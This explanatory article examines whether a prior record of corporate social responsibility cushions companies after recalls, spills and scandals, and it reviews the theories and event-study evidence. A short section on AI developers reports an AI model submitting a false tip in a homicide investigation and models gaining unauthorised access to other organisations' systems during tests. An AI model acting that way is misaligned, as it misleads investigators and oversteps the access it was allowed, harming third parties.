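# Corporate social responsibility as reputational insurance after crises

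## What reputational insurance means

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society or the environment beyond what the law and its contracts require. Reputational insurance is the idea that a good CSR record, built before a crisis, reduces the punishment a company receives afterward. The punishment can come from customers who stop buying, investors who sell, regulators who open an investigation or courts that set a fine. Management scholars developed the idea in the 2000s, largely to explain why a profit-seeking company would give money away.

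Guidant and Boston Scientific, two American makers of stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open, provide an example. When Guidant recalled a stent in 2003, its shares rose 3.1% more than market movements could explain. When Boston Scientific recalled one in 2004, its shares lost 18.9% on the same measure. Both companies recalled products again in 2006, and Boston Scientific's shares lost 12.06% while Guidant's lost 4.9%. *CSR as Reputation Insurance* (Minor and Morgan, 2011) compares these figures with the two companies' records. By 2002, a rating firm had recorded two concerns about Boston Scientific's products and one about Guidant's. That year, regulators also opened a criminal investigation into Boston Scientific's past recalls, which did not include Guidant.

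Guidant may have lost less because investors who think a company is careful blame a recall on bad luck, while investors who have seen repeated trouble blame bad management. But the case is only suggestive, as Minor and Morgan admit. The two companies had nearly the same ratings for doing good and differed in how far they had avoided harm. The pattern also doesn't always hold. Guidant lost 6.5% on a recall in 2001, when its ratings looked much like Boston Scientific's in 1998, yet Boston Scientific's shares rose 5.54% on its 1998 recall. The comparison also doesn't account for how serious each recall was.

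*The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) defines CSR loosely enough that a company's actions need only *appear* to further some social good, so work that changes only how the company looks can qualify. Substantive work lowers the chance or severity of harm, whether or not outsiders can see it, while cosmetic work makes the company look safer without lowering either. Cosmetic work can still benefit someone. For example, a toy maker's gift to a children's hospital helps the hospital, but it does not remove the lead from the toy maker's paint.

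Outsiders often see the good a company does but not the harm it avoids. Minor and Morgan give the example of a manager who turns down the cheapest supplier because of how that supplier treats its workers. The cost is the difference between the cheapest price and the next one, which doesn't appear on the income statement or in the local paper. Charitable donations are easy to add up. Minor and Morgan advise managers that community investments bring little reputational benefit if nobody notices them, which on its own would favor donations. But they also think that avoiding harm may bring more benefit than an equal amount of doing good, because a careless manager can copy a donation much more easily than years of checking suppliers.

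### The insurance analogy

A factory owner who insures against fire pays a premium every year. If the factory burns, the insurer pays a sum fixed in the contract or calculated from its terms. With CSR, the premium is the money a company spends on good works, which is simply a cost in an ordinary year. The insured event is anything that turns people against the company, such as a recall, an oil spill or a plant closure. The payout is a loss the company avoids, for example when a boycott never starts or a regulator settles for a warning.

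Reputational insurance protects what Godfrey calls relational wealth, the part of a company's value that depends on how others regard it. Godfrey includes employees' commitment, suppliers' trust, customers' view of the brand, and the company's legitimacy with communities and regulators. These stakeholders also act as the insurer, because they decide how harshly to punish the company after a crisis.

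Companies use this indirect method because they have few alternatives. A manufacturer can hedge raw material prices in the futures market and exchange rates in the currency market, but Minor and Morgan see no obvious market for reputation risk. Godfrey explains the gap with six textbook conditions for a working insurance market: many similar things to insure, accidental losses, measurable losses, losses too small to ruin the insurer, a calculable chance of loss, and a premium that buyers can afford.

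Conventional insurance works best when the insured assets are similar and losses are accidental and measurable. Relational wealth, the value of a company's relationships with groups such as customers and suppliers, meets none of these conditions. Each relationship is particular to the company and the people on the other side of it. Managers often do the damage deliberately, as when they close a plant or pay suppliers late. Customer loyalty has no recorded price, so nobody can say how much of it a scandal destroyed, especially when the loss spreads over many countries and years.

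Godfrey also works out how much of this cover a company should buy. Suppose it has assets *A* that a scandal can't affect and relational wealth *L* that it will lose with probability α. Without cover, its expected wealth is α*A* + (1 − α)(*A* + *L*). With full cover at a premium *p*, it has *A* + *L* − *p* for certain. These are equal when *p* = α*L*. If a company has $100 million of relational wealth and a 3% chance of losing it in a given year, which is roughly how often Minor and Morgan found a large American company facing a recall, good works that protected all of it would be worth $3 million a year. Spending more than that would be wasteful.

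A company more likely to do wrong therefore has reason to spend more on good works, so a long list of them can indicate higher risk as well as virtue. The calculation also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that stakeholders always forgive the company fully. If they forgave only half the time, the same good works would be worth $1.5 million. The second is that α is fixed, meaning that spending on good works doesn't change how the company behaves.

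The insurance analogy is weakest on certainty of payout, because there is no contract. Stakeholders decide after the event whether to give the company credit for its good works, based on what they know and feel by then. Godfrey describes how the oil company Unocal, which critics accused of complicity in repression around a gas pipeline in Burma, pointed to its spending on schools and health care in the region. It was up to the critics and the public whether to count that in its favor. Godfrey judges that no record of giving could have protected Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in an accounting scandal, or its auditor Arthur Andersen.

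Unlike an ordinary insurance premium, which at worst is wasted, spending on social responsibility can add to the damage. The telephone company AT&T had long donated to Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion, but stopped in 1990 under pressure from anti-abortion groups. According to Godfrey, AT&T had already lost goodwill among opponents of abortion by donating, and it then lost the goodwill of everyone else who cared when it stopped. Giving can also backfire when people see it as an attempt to buy favour.

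Reputational insurance also differs from fire insurance, in which the insurer both collects the premiums and pays the claims. Here a charity may receive the company's donation, while forgiveness comes from customers and regulators, some of whom the company may have harmed.

### Where the idea came from

Godfrey, a professor of strategy at Brigham Young University, summed up the argument as "good deeds earn chits" and set out to make it rigorous. The article deals mainly with philanthropy, which Godfrey defines as giving for which the company gets nothing specific in exchange. Money for a new school building qualifies, but money for a sports arena that will carry the company's name does not. Godfrey holds that the same reasoning applies to other voluntary good works. Such works build up moral capital, a store of goodwill that softens later punishment.

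The article responded to decades of inconclusive research on whether responsible companies make more money. Godfrey cites a review by Margolis and Walsh of ninety studies published since 1970, of which 48 showed a positive link, many of them with doubtful data or measures. The insurance idea could explain these mixed results. Minor and Morgan compare the problem to judging earthquake insurance in San Francisco by ten years of premiums and claims. In a decade without a large earthquake, the policy looks like a terrible investment, and its value can be seen only by looking at what happens when an earthquake strikes. In *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested parts of the 2005 theory on firms that had suffered a negative event.

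Franklin reached a similar view in *Just good business*, a special report that The Economist published in January 2008, which described CSR as three layers. The bottom layer was traditional philanthropy, typically about 1% of pre-tax profits. The middle layer was "a branch of risk management", which had grown up after disasters such as the Bhopal pesticide factory explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The top layer was the fashionable hope that good works create value. Companies under attack drew up codes of conduct and opened talks with campaigners, often belatedly, according to Franklin. Such late efforts make poor insurance. Godfrey insists that goodwill has to exist before the crisis, because a company that already needs it has no time to build it.

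### How researchers measure the payout

Researchers cannot directly observe a loss that did not happen, so they have to infer it by comparing companies. They usually use an event study, which compares how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would normally have moved.

Suppose the stock market rises 1% on the day a company announces a recall. The company's share price normally moves one for one with the market, so without the news it should have risen 1%, but it falls 3%. The abnormal return, the part of the day's return that general market movements do not explain, is −3% − 1% = −4%, a loss of $800 million for a company worth $20 billion. Because news sometimes leaks, Minor and Morgan also include the day before the announcement. If the share price fell 1% that day while the market was flat, the two-day abnormal return is −5%.

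A single such figure is not evidence of insurance, so researchers collect many events and check whether companies with good records lose less, on average, than companies with poor ones. Even then, as Minor and Morgan concede, the change in share price combines lost goodwill with the direct cost of refunds, repairs and lawsuits. A company whose recall cost little would therefore look well insured. The method also measures only the expectations of investors, who are one of several audiences a company has.

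Researchers often tell good records from poor ones using an ESG rating, a commercial score of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. Many of the older studies use the KLD ratings, an American dataset that starts in 1991 and is named after the firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini. It lists a company's responsibility "strengths" and "concerns" separately. In the stent case, the product rating had a strengths score and a concerns score, each running from 0 to 4 with one point per issue. Extra quality control could count as a strength, and a dispute with regulators over product safety as a concern.

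Keeping strengths and concerns separate matters because the public may treat two companies with the same net score very differently in a scandal. A company with two strengths and two concerns has a net score of zero, and so does a company that has done nothing notable, good or bad. Ratings also contain errors, which weaken any study that relies on them.

### Why the question arises for AI developers

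Some AI developers now present safety as part of their identity. Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, described its processes for responsible development and its progress on voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub. When it offered shares to the public, it told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal form, which obliges it to balance profit against a public benefit, fits its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

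A developer with that profile still has incidents. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reported a statement by Philadelphia police officials that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation that July. The company conceded in its filing that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies must list their risks when they go public, so such disclosures are at least partly a legal duty rather than CSR.

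Ordinary insurance may not cover the worst cases. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such an incident would fail Godfrey's condition that losses be too small to ruin the insurer. Goodwill would be a strange substitute for insurance, since forgiveness reduces what the company pays but not the harm to everyone else.

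Like AT&T, AI developers face audiences that disagree about what counts as good conduct. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal might earn the company credit with some customers, but the government penalized it. Nolan writes that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

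None of this shows that Anthropic or any other developer does safety work to buy leniency, but it does show why the motive could matter. Motive is one of three separate questions that the phrase "reputational insurance" covers. The most studied is whether a good record reduces punishment. The third is whether the record changes how careful the company is. A factory owner with fire insurance may neglect the sprinklers, and economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A company that counts on forgiveness might become careless in the same way, or it might take care to protect a reputation that took years to build.

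If customers and officials forgive a developer based on what they can see, a developer that wants their forgiveness has reason to spend on published commitments and polished reports before it spends on tests that nobody outside will hear about. If they can tell substantive work from cosmetic work, the developer would have reason to fund the tests.

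## Two theories of why a good record would reduce blame

Two main theories explain why people might go easier on a company with a good record. Godfrey argues that sincere good works of almost any kind earn goodwill, which makes people punish the company less. Minor and Morgan argue that people are trying to work out whether the company was careless, and its record helps them decide. If Godfrey is right, a toy maker's gift to a hospital could soften the reaction to lead paint on its toys, but if Minor and Morgan are right, it matters much more whether the company had been testing its paint.

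### Moral capital

Godfrey argues that people approve of a gift that fits their values, ignore one that has nothing to do with them, and resent one whose cause they oppose. The same gift can lose its value when opinion shifts. Large companies supported the Boy Scouts of America for years because most Americans approved. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld the organization's right to exclude people over their sexual orientation, and sponsors including Levi Strauss and Wells Fargo stopped giving. Godfrey argues that they stopped because the donations now pleased mainly conservatives and offended people who valued tolerance.

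Because companies do not have to give, people also judge their motives for giving. Godfrey distinguishes giving that expresses a company's real character from ingratiation, which is giving to win favor. Disapproval of either the gift or the motive is enough to produce negative moral capital, even if people approve of the other.

Godfrey recommends philanthropy because it protects shareholders' wealth, but also warns that giving is unlikely to protect a company if it looks purely economic. A company that gives for the reason Godfrey recommends therefore risks losing the protection if people recognize its motive. To reduce this risk, Godfrey advises companies to support causes close to their own values, publish what they give and keep giving. The retailer Target, for example, set its giving at 5% of profits, which makes it harder to accuse the company of giving only when it needs goodwill.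 But a company that gave purely for insurance would also have reason to give every year, so steady giving is weak evidence of sincerity.

The next step comes from criminal law, where the common law normally treats a harmful act as an offense only if the person had a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning that they intended the harm, knew it would follow, or were reckless or negligent. Courts cannot observe a state of mind, so they infer it. For companies, American federal sentencing guidelines do this with a "culpability score", which depends partly on whether the company had a serious compliance program, reported its own offense, or had offended before.

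Godfrey thinks that customers, employees and neighbors reason in roughly the same way after a company does something harmful, and that moral capital serves as evidence of the company's good character. If they already believe the company is decent, they are less likely to conclude that it knew about the danger or didn't care. They then lose less trust in it and impose fewer or milder penalties, which protects relationships that the company can't insure.

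Charity should help most when people have little else to judge a company by, for example when the law is undeveloped or people disagree about what is ethical. It should help somewhat less when the company's other conduct is also good, because it only confirms what people already think. It should help least when the company's other conduct contradicts it, since people may see the giving as hypocrisy.

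Some of this fits what psychologists have found about judgments of individuals. In *Principles of moral accounting*, Johnson and Ahn report nine studies of how people weigh a good act against a bad one, such as littering and then picking up the same amount of litter. Good acts reduced blame but didn't cancel it, even when they fully made up for the harm. Doing much more good barely helped, which suggests that a company can't earn much more forgiveness simply by giving more.

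Johnson and Ahn's participants also gave more credit for a good act that came after the harm than for one that came before it. This is a problem for reputational insurance, which depends on good works done before the harm. Participants also gave more credit when the good act made up for a similar kind of harm. This similarity is central to the rival theory but has no special role in Godfrey's.

### Benefit of the doubt

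Minor and Morgan illustrate the difference between bad luck and bad management with Mattel, which in 2007 recalled a huge number of toys because their paint contained high levels of lead. The recall was going to be expensive whatever people thought of Mattel. But the company would also suffer long-term damage if people decided that it had neglected its Chinese suppliers, rather than made an honest mistake that could happen to a careful company.

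Investors care whether an accident came from negligence or bad luck because negligence suggests that more accidents are coming, so the share price should fall by more than the cost of this one. Regulators have limited staff, and Minor and Morgan expect them to pursue a company less aggressively if it seems to have been unlucky. A good record therefore helps little when the cause is obvious, as with a flood, because nobody would blame the company anyway.

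The two theories overlap, because evidence of a company's good character also gives people a reason to think an accident was innocent. They differ over what counts as evidence. Minor and Morgan treat charity as weak evidence of care, because it is easy to copy. Minor (2015) distinguishes the two more sharply in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, arguing that only care related to the accident changes beliefs about negligence, while charity works through goodwill.

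*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) provides some evidence that both processes exist. In its experiments, participants judged someone who had done good and then behaved badly. When the bad behavior was blatant, only unrelated good deeds helped. Participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment if the person had fought teenage drug use, but not if the person had fought sexual harassment, because that made the person look like a hypocrite.

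When it was unclear whether the behavior was harassment, both kinds of good deed helped, but only the related kind changed how participants interpreted the behavior. This is close to the distinction between moral capital and benefit of the doubt, although the participants were judging people, not companies.

These experiments also suggest that relevant care may help a company while the facts are unclear but hurt it once they are clear. Similarly, *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) predicts that investors will be more lenient toward a responsible company after an ordinary business failure, but may be harsher if the failure is itself social or environmental.

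### A model that contains both

In Minor's model, a manager chooses whether to invest in responsible operations, such as better quality control, and whether to give to charity. Outsiders can see both choices, but not how much day-to-day care the manager chooses to take. Together, the care and the quality control determine *s*, the chance that the company is in a low-risk state rather than a high-risk one.

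An accident can happen in either state. Its chance is p_l in the low-risk state and p_h, which is larger, in the high-risk state. After an accident, outsiders don't know which state the company was in. They estimate the chance that it was the high-risk one, which Minor treats as being at fault, using Bayes' rule:

ρ = (1 − s)p_h / [(1 − s)p_h + s·p_l]

The company then loses ρK/(1 + M) of its value, where *K* is what it would lose if everyone were certain it was at fault and *M* is its moral capital. Relevant care reduces the loss by lowering ρ, and charity reduces it by raising *M*.

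Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% a year in the high-risk state and 2% in the low-risk state, and a company that is certainly at fault loses 6% of its value. Take 1,000 companies with no moral capital and *s* = 0.5. In a year, the 500 in the high-risk state have 50 accidents and the 500 in the low-risk state have 10. So 50 of the 60 accidents, or 83%, happen at high-risk companies. Outsiders who know this will impose 83% of the full penalty, or 5.0% of the company's value.

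If better quality control raises *s* to 0.8, the 200 high-risk companies have 20 accidents and the 800 low-risk companies have 16. High-risk companies now account for 56% of the 36 accidents, so the loss after each one falls to 3.3%. The company has fewer accidents and gets less blame for each one.

Charity worth *M* = 0.5 would also cut the loss to 3.3% if nothing else changed. But the model predicts that companies will take less care. If *s* falls to 0.4, there will be 68 accidents per 1,000 companies, 88% of them at high-risk companies. Even so, each accident will cost the company only 3.5% of its value, because people forgive part of what they would otherwise punish.

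| | Accident chance per year | Belief that the company was at fault | Loss after an accident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special record (s = 0.5, M = 0) | 6.0% | 83% | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| Relevant care (s = 0.8, M = 0) | 3.6% | 56% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Charity, and care slips (s = 0.4, M = 0.5) | 6.8% | 88% | 3.5% | 0.24% |

With charity, the company's expected loss falls by a fifth, from 0.30% to 0.24%, while accidents rise by 13%. These figures exclude the cost of the charity and the quality control, and they include the harm accidents do to other people only to the extent that the company is penalized for it.

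### Why care slips

Care costs money, and each extra bit costs more than the last. A manager keeps adding care until the next bit would cost more than it saves. The savings depend on how expensive an accident would be, so anything that makes accidents cheaper for the company also makes care less worthwhile. In Minor's equations, the amount of care is directly proportional to the loss the company expects after an accident.

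Suppose a $20 billion company can spend $6 million a year on inspections that raise *s* from 0.4 to 0.5, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 6.8% to 6.0%. Without moral capital, an accident costs the company 5% of its value, or $1 billion, so the inspections save an average of $8 million a year and are worth buying. With *M* = 0.5, an accident costs about $706 million and the same inspections save about $5.6 million a year, so the manager cancels them.

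Minor assumes, as Godfrey does, that managers try to maximize the company's value. But Godfrey's calculation of how much to give holds the chance of wrongdoing fixed, whereas in Minor's model that chance depends on what the company expects to pay. Moral hazard can therefore appear in a well-run company, without the manager being lazy or cheating the shareholders.

Outsiders can't see the inspections and expect the company to cut them, so they blame it more after an accident. The company would gain from keeping the inspections only if outsiders could check that it had. Its expected loss would then be $40 million a year instead of $48 million, a saving of $8 million that exceeds the $6 million cost of the inspections.

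Minor proves that relevant care can't undo itself by making accidents cheaper. Suppose a company with excellent quality control became so careless day to day that it was no more likely to be in the low-risk state than its rivals. Outsiders would then blame it as much as its rivals, and an accident would cost it just as much. But each hour of care achieves more at a company with good systems, so its manager would have reason to take more care than that.

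Both theories therefore predict a smaller loss after an accident, but they make opposite predictions about how often accidents happen. One predicts fewer accidents at companies that invest in relevant care, and the other predicts more at companies that give to charity. This let Minor test the theories against each other.

### Minor's test with product recalls

Minor collected recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* indexed between 1991 and 2012 and that involved companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Minor used KLD's product and community ratings as proxies for relevant care and charity, respectively. A company could earn a strength in the community rating by giving away more than 1.5% of its pre-tax profits over three years or by running an exceptional volunteer program.

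For each rating, Minor put companies into three groups. The low group had at least one concern, the medium group had neither concerns nor strengths, and the high group had strengths and no concerns. Minor then tested whether a company's ratings were linked to a recall the following year, allowing for its finances and industry.

The recall rates matched the theory. Companies with high product ratings had about 58% lower odds of a recall than companies with low ones, while companies with high community ratings had about 2.4 times the odds of companies with low ones.

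Share prices matched only half of the prediction. In a two-day event study, companies with high product ratings lost less than those with low ratings. The difference was about 2.5–3.2% of company value, or around $1 billion for the average company with a recall, which was worth about $37 billion. High community ratings brought no protection. The estimates suggested that companies with high community ratings lost somewhat more than those with low ones, though most estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

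So companies that gave more to charity had more recalls, as the model predicts, but they didn't get the forgiveness from investors that, in the model, leads to those recalls. If investors weren't forgiving, managers had little reason to take less care, unless they mistakenly expected leniency or got it from others, such as customers.

Minor's explanation is greenwashing, which here means charity done only for show. Outsiders can't tell it from real charity until an accident brings an investigation. When they find out, the company's moral capital falls below zero and its loss grows. In the example above, with *s* = 0.5, an *M* of −0.25 would raise the loss from 5.0% to 6.7%. If enough donors are pretending, charity will look useless or harmful on average, even though sincere donors still get some protection. Pretenders should also have fewer accidents than sincere donors, because exposure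 would cost them more.

This could be true, but the evidence for it is weak. The companies that lost significantly more value were in the medium community group, so Minor assumes that most of the greenwashing happened there. Yet companies in that group had, by definition, no community work that KLD thought worth recording, so they would have to be greenwashing with gifts too small for a rating firm to count. Minor also added this explanation after seeing the original prediction fail.

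### How well the result holds up

The share-price result rests on between 192 and 242 recalls, depending on which other factors Minor controlled for. That is a small sample to split among three product groups and three community groups while adjusting for industry and year. When Minor extended the measurement period to two days after the announcement, the estimated protection from high product ratings fell to 1.8–2.8%, and most versions of the estimate were no longer statistically significant. The estimate recovered when Minor added a third day. The effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

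The analysis of recall rates has much more data but a different problem. Minor collected recalls only for S&P 500 companies, and 500 companies over 22 years make 11,000 company-years, but the analysis contains 26,585. It probably includes many smaller companies that were counted as having no recalls because nobody looked for any. Large companies are more likely to have notable charity programs, so this could make charity and recalls appear correlated. Controlling for company size should remove some of the distortion, but perhaps not all.

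The same problem affects Minor's estimate of the value of good product conduct. Minor multiplies the $1 billion saving by a 0.9% yearly chance of a recall and gets $9 million a year. If the 242 recalls all came from S&P 500 companies, the chance was closer to 2.2%, and the saving would be $22 million a year.

It is also unclear what the product rating measures. A recent controversy over product safety counts as a concern, so the low group includes companies that were already having trouble with their products. It isn't surprising that they had more recalls the next year. The medium group had as few recalls as the high group, so the benefit seems to come from having no recorded problems. Product strengths, such as an exceptional quality program, didn't reduce recalls further.

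Minor also tested the individual items within the ratings against share prices. A company's safety record had no detectable effect, although it should have mattered most if investors were asking whether a recall was the company's fault. The only item that came close to a detectable effect was a record of disputes over practices such as price fixing, which was associated with an extra 3% loss. Minor takes this as a sign that the ratings capture corporate citizenship more broadly, not just product safety. But investors may then be treating the product rating partly as a sign of general character, which is closer to Godfrey's theory than to the one Minor was using the rating to test.

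A recall is also partly a choice. Oh, Bae and colleagues (2019) treat a voluntary recall as what a responsible company does when it finds a defect. If charitable companies are quicker to announce their defects, they will have more recalls without being any less careful.

The cause could also run the other way, because companies that expect trouble have more reason to buy goodwill. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2011) followed nearly 3,000 American companies from 1991 to 2005, using the same KLD ratings. When a company's concerns increased, its strengths tended to increase modestly the following year. A rise of one standard deviation in concerns went with a rise of about a tenth of a standard deviation in strengths. Kotchen and Moon called the relationship causal in the working paper but left the word out of the abstract of the journal version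 (2012).

The link from product problems to community work would matter most for Minor's result. Kotchen and Moon estimated that this link was positive, but not precisely enough to rule out zero. Problems with corporate governance, such as excessive executive pay, had a clearer effect. Companies responded by doing more community work and treating employees better, but didn't improve their governance. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *When disasters strike, companies polish their image more than their operations*, companies also raise their CSR scores after environmental disasters, but not in the areas most closely tied to environmental risk.

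### Charity and oil spills

Data on oil spills avoid the problem that voluntary recalls pose, because American law requires companies to report spills. In *Winning us with trifles*, Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018) built their own model of philanthropy as insurance and tested it on American oil companies. They found that companies that donated more went on to spill more. According to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*, each $100,000 in donations was associated with between $160,000 and $1.9 million of damage from spills the following year.

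The pattern appeared only for spills that the company could have controlled, and only in states where it faced weaker scrutiny. That makes company size a less likely explanation, since bigger oil companies may give more and spill more, but they should also have more unpreventable spills. Luo and colleagues, unlike Minor, found that the donations provided some protection. The ESSEC Philanthropy Chair's *Using philanthropy as insurance* adds that the protection was stronger for accidents caused by negligence. This is hard to explain if people were only asking whether the company had been careless, and fits better with the idea that goodwill softens the punishment.

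Moral hazard or adverse selection could explain why generous companies have more spills. In insurance, adverse selection means that the people most likely to make a claim buy the most cover. Similarly, an oil company that knows its pipelines are in bad condition has more reason to donate before one leaks. Luo and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a mixture of the two.

A regulator would want to know which explanation is more important. If goodwill makes companies careless, reducing the credit they get for charity should prevent some spills. If accident-prone companies give more, doing so would prevent few or none, but the regulator could use a sudden increase in donations to decide which pipelines to inspect.

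## Stock-price studies of firms hit by scandals and recalls

Most event studies that tested whether well-regarded companies lose less value after a scandal or recall found that they do, at least in part of their data. But the difference is usually small and often hard to distinguish from chance, and researchers disagree about which socially responsible activities produce it. Investors may also underestimate the damage to well-rated companies, in which case the loss is only delayed.

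### Which good works protect a company

Godfrey and colleagues collected 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They divided CSR into "technical" CSR, which benefits trading partners such as customers and suppliers, and "institutional" CSR, which benefits society at large and groups that don't trade with the company. Only institutional CSR gave companies an insurance-like benefit when news of the actions broke. This fits the theory of moral capital, because a company has an obvious commercial reason to treat its customers well and a less obvious one to support a local school.

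Minor found the opposite in a study of recalls. Good product ratings, which concern customers and therefore trading partners, protected companies, while good community ratings didn't. Both studies used the KLD ratings, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain the conflict, but the choice of events might. A product rating helps investors judge a recall but has little bearing on a bribery case.

Yun (2024), in *The Impact of ESG Disasters on Green and Brown Firms*, tested whether a company's good record has to match the type of scandal to protect it. Companies with good environmental and social ratings lost less after environmental and social incidents, but mostly not after governance incidents such as fraud. Good governance ratings gave no detectable protection after environmental and social incidents. This supports Minor and Morgan's view that people use the record as evidence about the particular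 accident. But community relations and the treatment of employees both count as social, so the test can't show whether charity helps a company that has injured its workers.

Other evidence favors Godfrey's finding over Minor's. According to Yun, Krüger (2015) found smaller losses when a firm had strong community relations and the bad news concerned either the community or the firm's products. Minor found no benefit from a community record when the trouble was with products. Godfrey and colleagues had 178 events and Minor had about 200 recalls, so one of the two results could also be due to chance.

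### Doing good and avoiding harm

Minor and Morgan asked whether doing good matters more than avoiding harm. They studied 184 recalls by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2006 and used KLD ratings to sort the companies into four groups: those that stood out for doing good, for doing harm, for both, or for neither.

| Company's record | Recalls | Average abnormal return | Standard deviation | Standard error of the average |
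|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97 | 0.68 |
| Neither | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63 | 0.62 |
| Harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86 | 0.64 |
| Good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97 | 1.73 |

The 2.51% loss in the bottom row is about $500 million for a company worth $20 billion, compared with $180 million for a company that did harm and made no attempt to compensate. Minor and Morgan conclude that good works combined with bad conduct are worse than no good works at all, because investors see the good works as cover for the bad conduct.

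The numbers are too noisy to support this. The standard deviation measures how widely the returns within a group are spread. Dividing it by the square root of the number of recalls gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the group's average is likely to be off. The gap between the last two rows is 1.61 percentage points, with a standard error of √(1.73² + 0.64²) = 1.84. Researchers normally call a gap statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is 0.87 times. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 5.4 points worse for the companies that did both to 2.1 points better.

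A few recalls with large losses may account for most of the gap. Boston Scientific, the stent maker, had both a product strength and product concerns when it recalled stents in 1999, 2004 and 2006. Its shares lost 5.66%, 18.9% and 12.06%, respectively. If those three recalls are among the 27, they account for more than half of the group's total loss, and the other 24 averaged a loss of 1.30%.

The strongest evidence for a cushion in these figures is the 2-point gap between companies that did only good and companies that did only harm, which is slightly more than twice its standard error. But four groups make six comparisons, so one gap of this size isn't surprising by chance. Many of the recalls were also trivial, including one of a Black & Decker toaster.

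With the groups merged, avoiding harm appears more likely to matter than doing good. Companies that did good lost 1.02% on average and companies that didn't lost 0.74%, so doing good brought no advantage by itself. Companies that avoided harm lost 0.09%, while companies that did harm lost 1.30%. That gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, which is suggestive at best.

Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found a similar pattern in environmental news after searching the *Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009 for articles about American companies. Across 156 reports of environmental harm, such as spills and toxic waste, share prices fell by an average of 0.65% over two days. In the 47 cases where KLD ratings from the year before were available, each environmental concern on the company's record was associated with an extra loss of 0.29 percentage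 points, and each strength with a loss 0.26 points smaller.

So greener companies lost less. The estimate for concerns was 2.3 times its standard error and the estimate for strengths was 1.75 times, so the evidence that companies with fewer concerns lost less is again stronger than the evidence that companies with more strengths did. Both estimates come from a model that fits eight explanatory variables to 47 events, too few for Flammer to also adjust for differences between industries.

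### Harsher punishment and repeated scandals

Flammer mainly found that investors reacted more harshly to harmful news over time. The average loss was 0.42% in the 1980s, too small to distinguish from zero, then 0.66% in the 1990s and 1.12% in the 2000s. Over the same decades, the average gain on good environmental news shrank from 1.19% to 0.68%. Flammer attributes both trends to green behavior becoming the norm, so that a company got less credit for following it and more blame for breaking it. If this is right, protection became more valuable while each new green program earned less credit.

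Exxon accounts for 36 of the 156 harmful reports, largely because of its 1989 oil spill in Alaska, but the overall average hardly changes without them. More seriously, Flammer could adjust for the type of event but not its size, and the later spills and leaks may simply have been worse.

Under Godfrey's theory, a company must build up goodwill before a crisis. Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, tested how much a long record of social responsibility helps. They gathered 1,384 negative events, such as lawsuits and pollution, at 399 large American companies between 2000 and 2008, and compared each company's KLD score with its industry's average. Besides the current score, they calculated a long-term score that gave the three previous years weights of one half, one quarter and one eighth, starting with the most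 recent.

Only the long-term score was associated with smaller losses. On the most plausible reading of the article's units, a company that had scored twice its industry's average for three years lost about 0.8 percentage points less over the seven days around the event. The current year's score made no detectable difference, so a company that starts socially responsible activities shortly before a scandal is unlikely to get much protection from them.

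Shiu and Yang also looked at bonds. Bondholders have less at stake in a scandal, because a company has to pay them before its shareholders. They conclude that a long record of social responsibility protects bond prices too, but in the full sample the effect on bonds was not statistically significant. The effect appeared weakly among financial companies and companies that sell to consumers.

The best-known claim in Shiu and Yang's article is that the protection works once and disappears after a company's second negative event, which they describe as a "credibility cliff". The decline in their estimates looks more gradual. Each unit of long-term score went with a seven-day loss that was 0.77 percentage points smaller at the first event, 0.58 points smaller at the second, and 0.30 points smaller at the third. The second estimate is no longer statistically significant, but the drop from 0.77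 to 0.58 is only about a third of the standard error of that difference. Stakeholders may well lose patience with repeat offenders, but these data don't show that they lose it all at once.

### When someone else is partly to blame

A data breach usually involves an outside attacker, so people can see the company as either careless or unlucky. Chamberlain, Khokhar and Liao (2025), in *Firm value and the role of CSR*, studied American breaches using two sources of ESG ratings. The share prices of companies with higher pre-breach scores fell significantly less.

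ESG ratings cover far more than computer security, so this result suggests that the protection comes from general goodwill rather than from a company's care about security. But well-managed companies may have both better ratings and better security, and so lose less data or deal with the breach faster. Investors would then be reacting to a less serious breach.

In 2002 the public learned that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had shredded documents about its audit of Enron. Its other clients hadn't caused the crisis, but their shares fell because investors no longer trusted their accounts. Sanchez, Linthicum and Reitenga compared 147 of these clients with similar companies that used other auditors. The University of Arkansas' *Social Responsibility Does Not Mitigate Negative Market Response Due to Crisis* reports that they found no evidence that a good CSR record reduced the loss.

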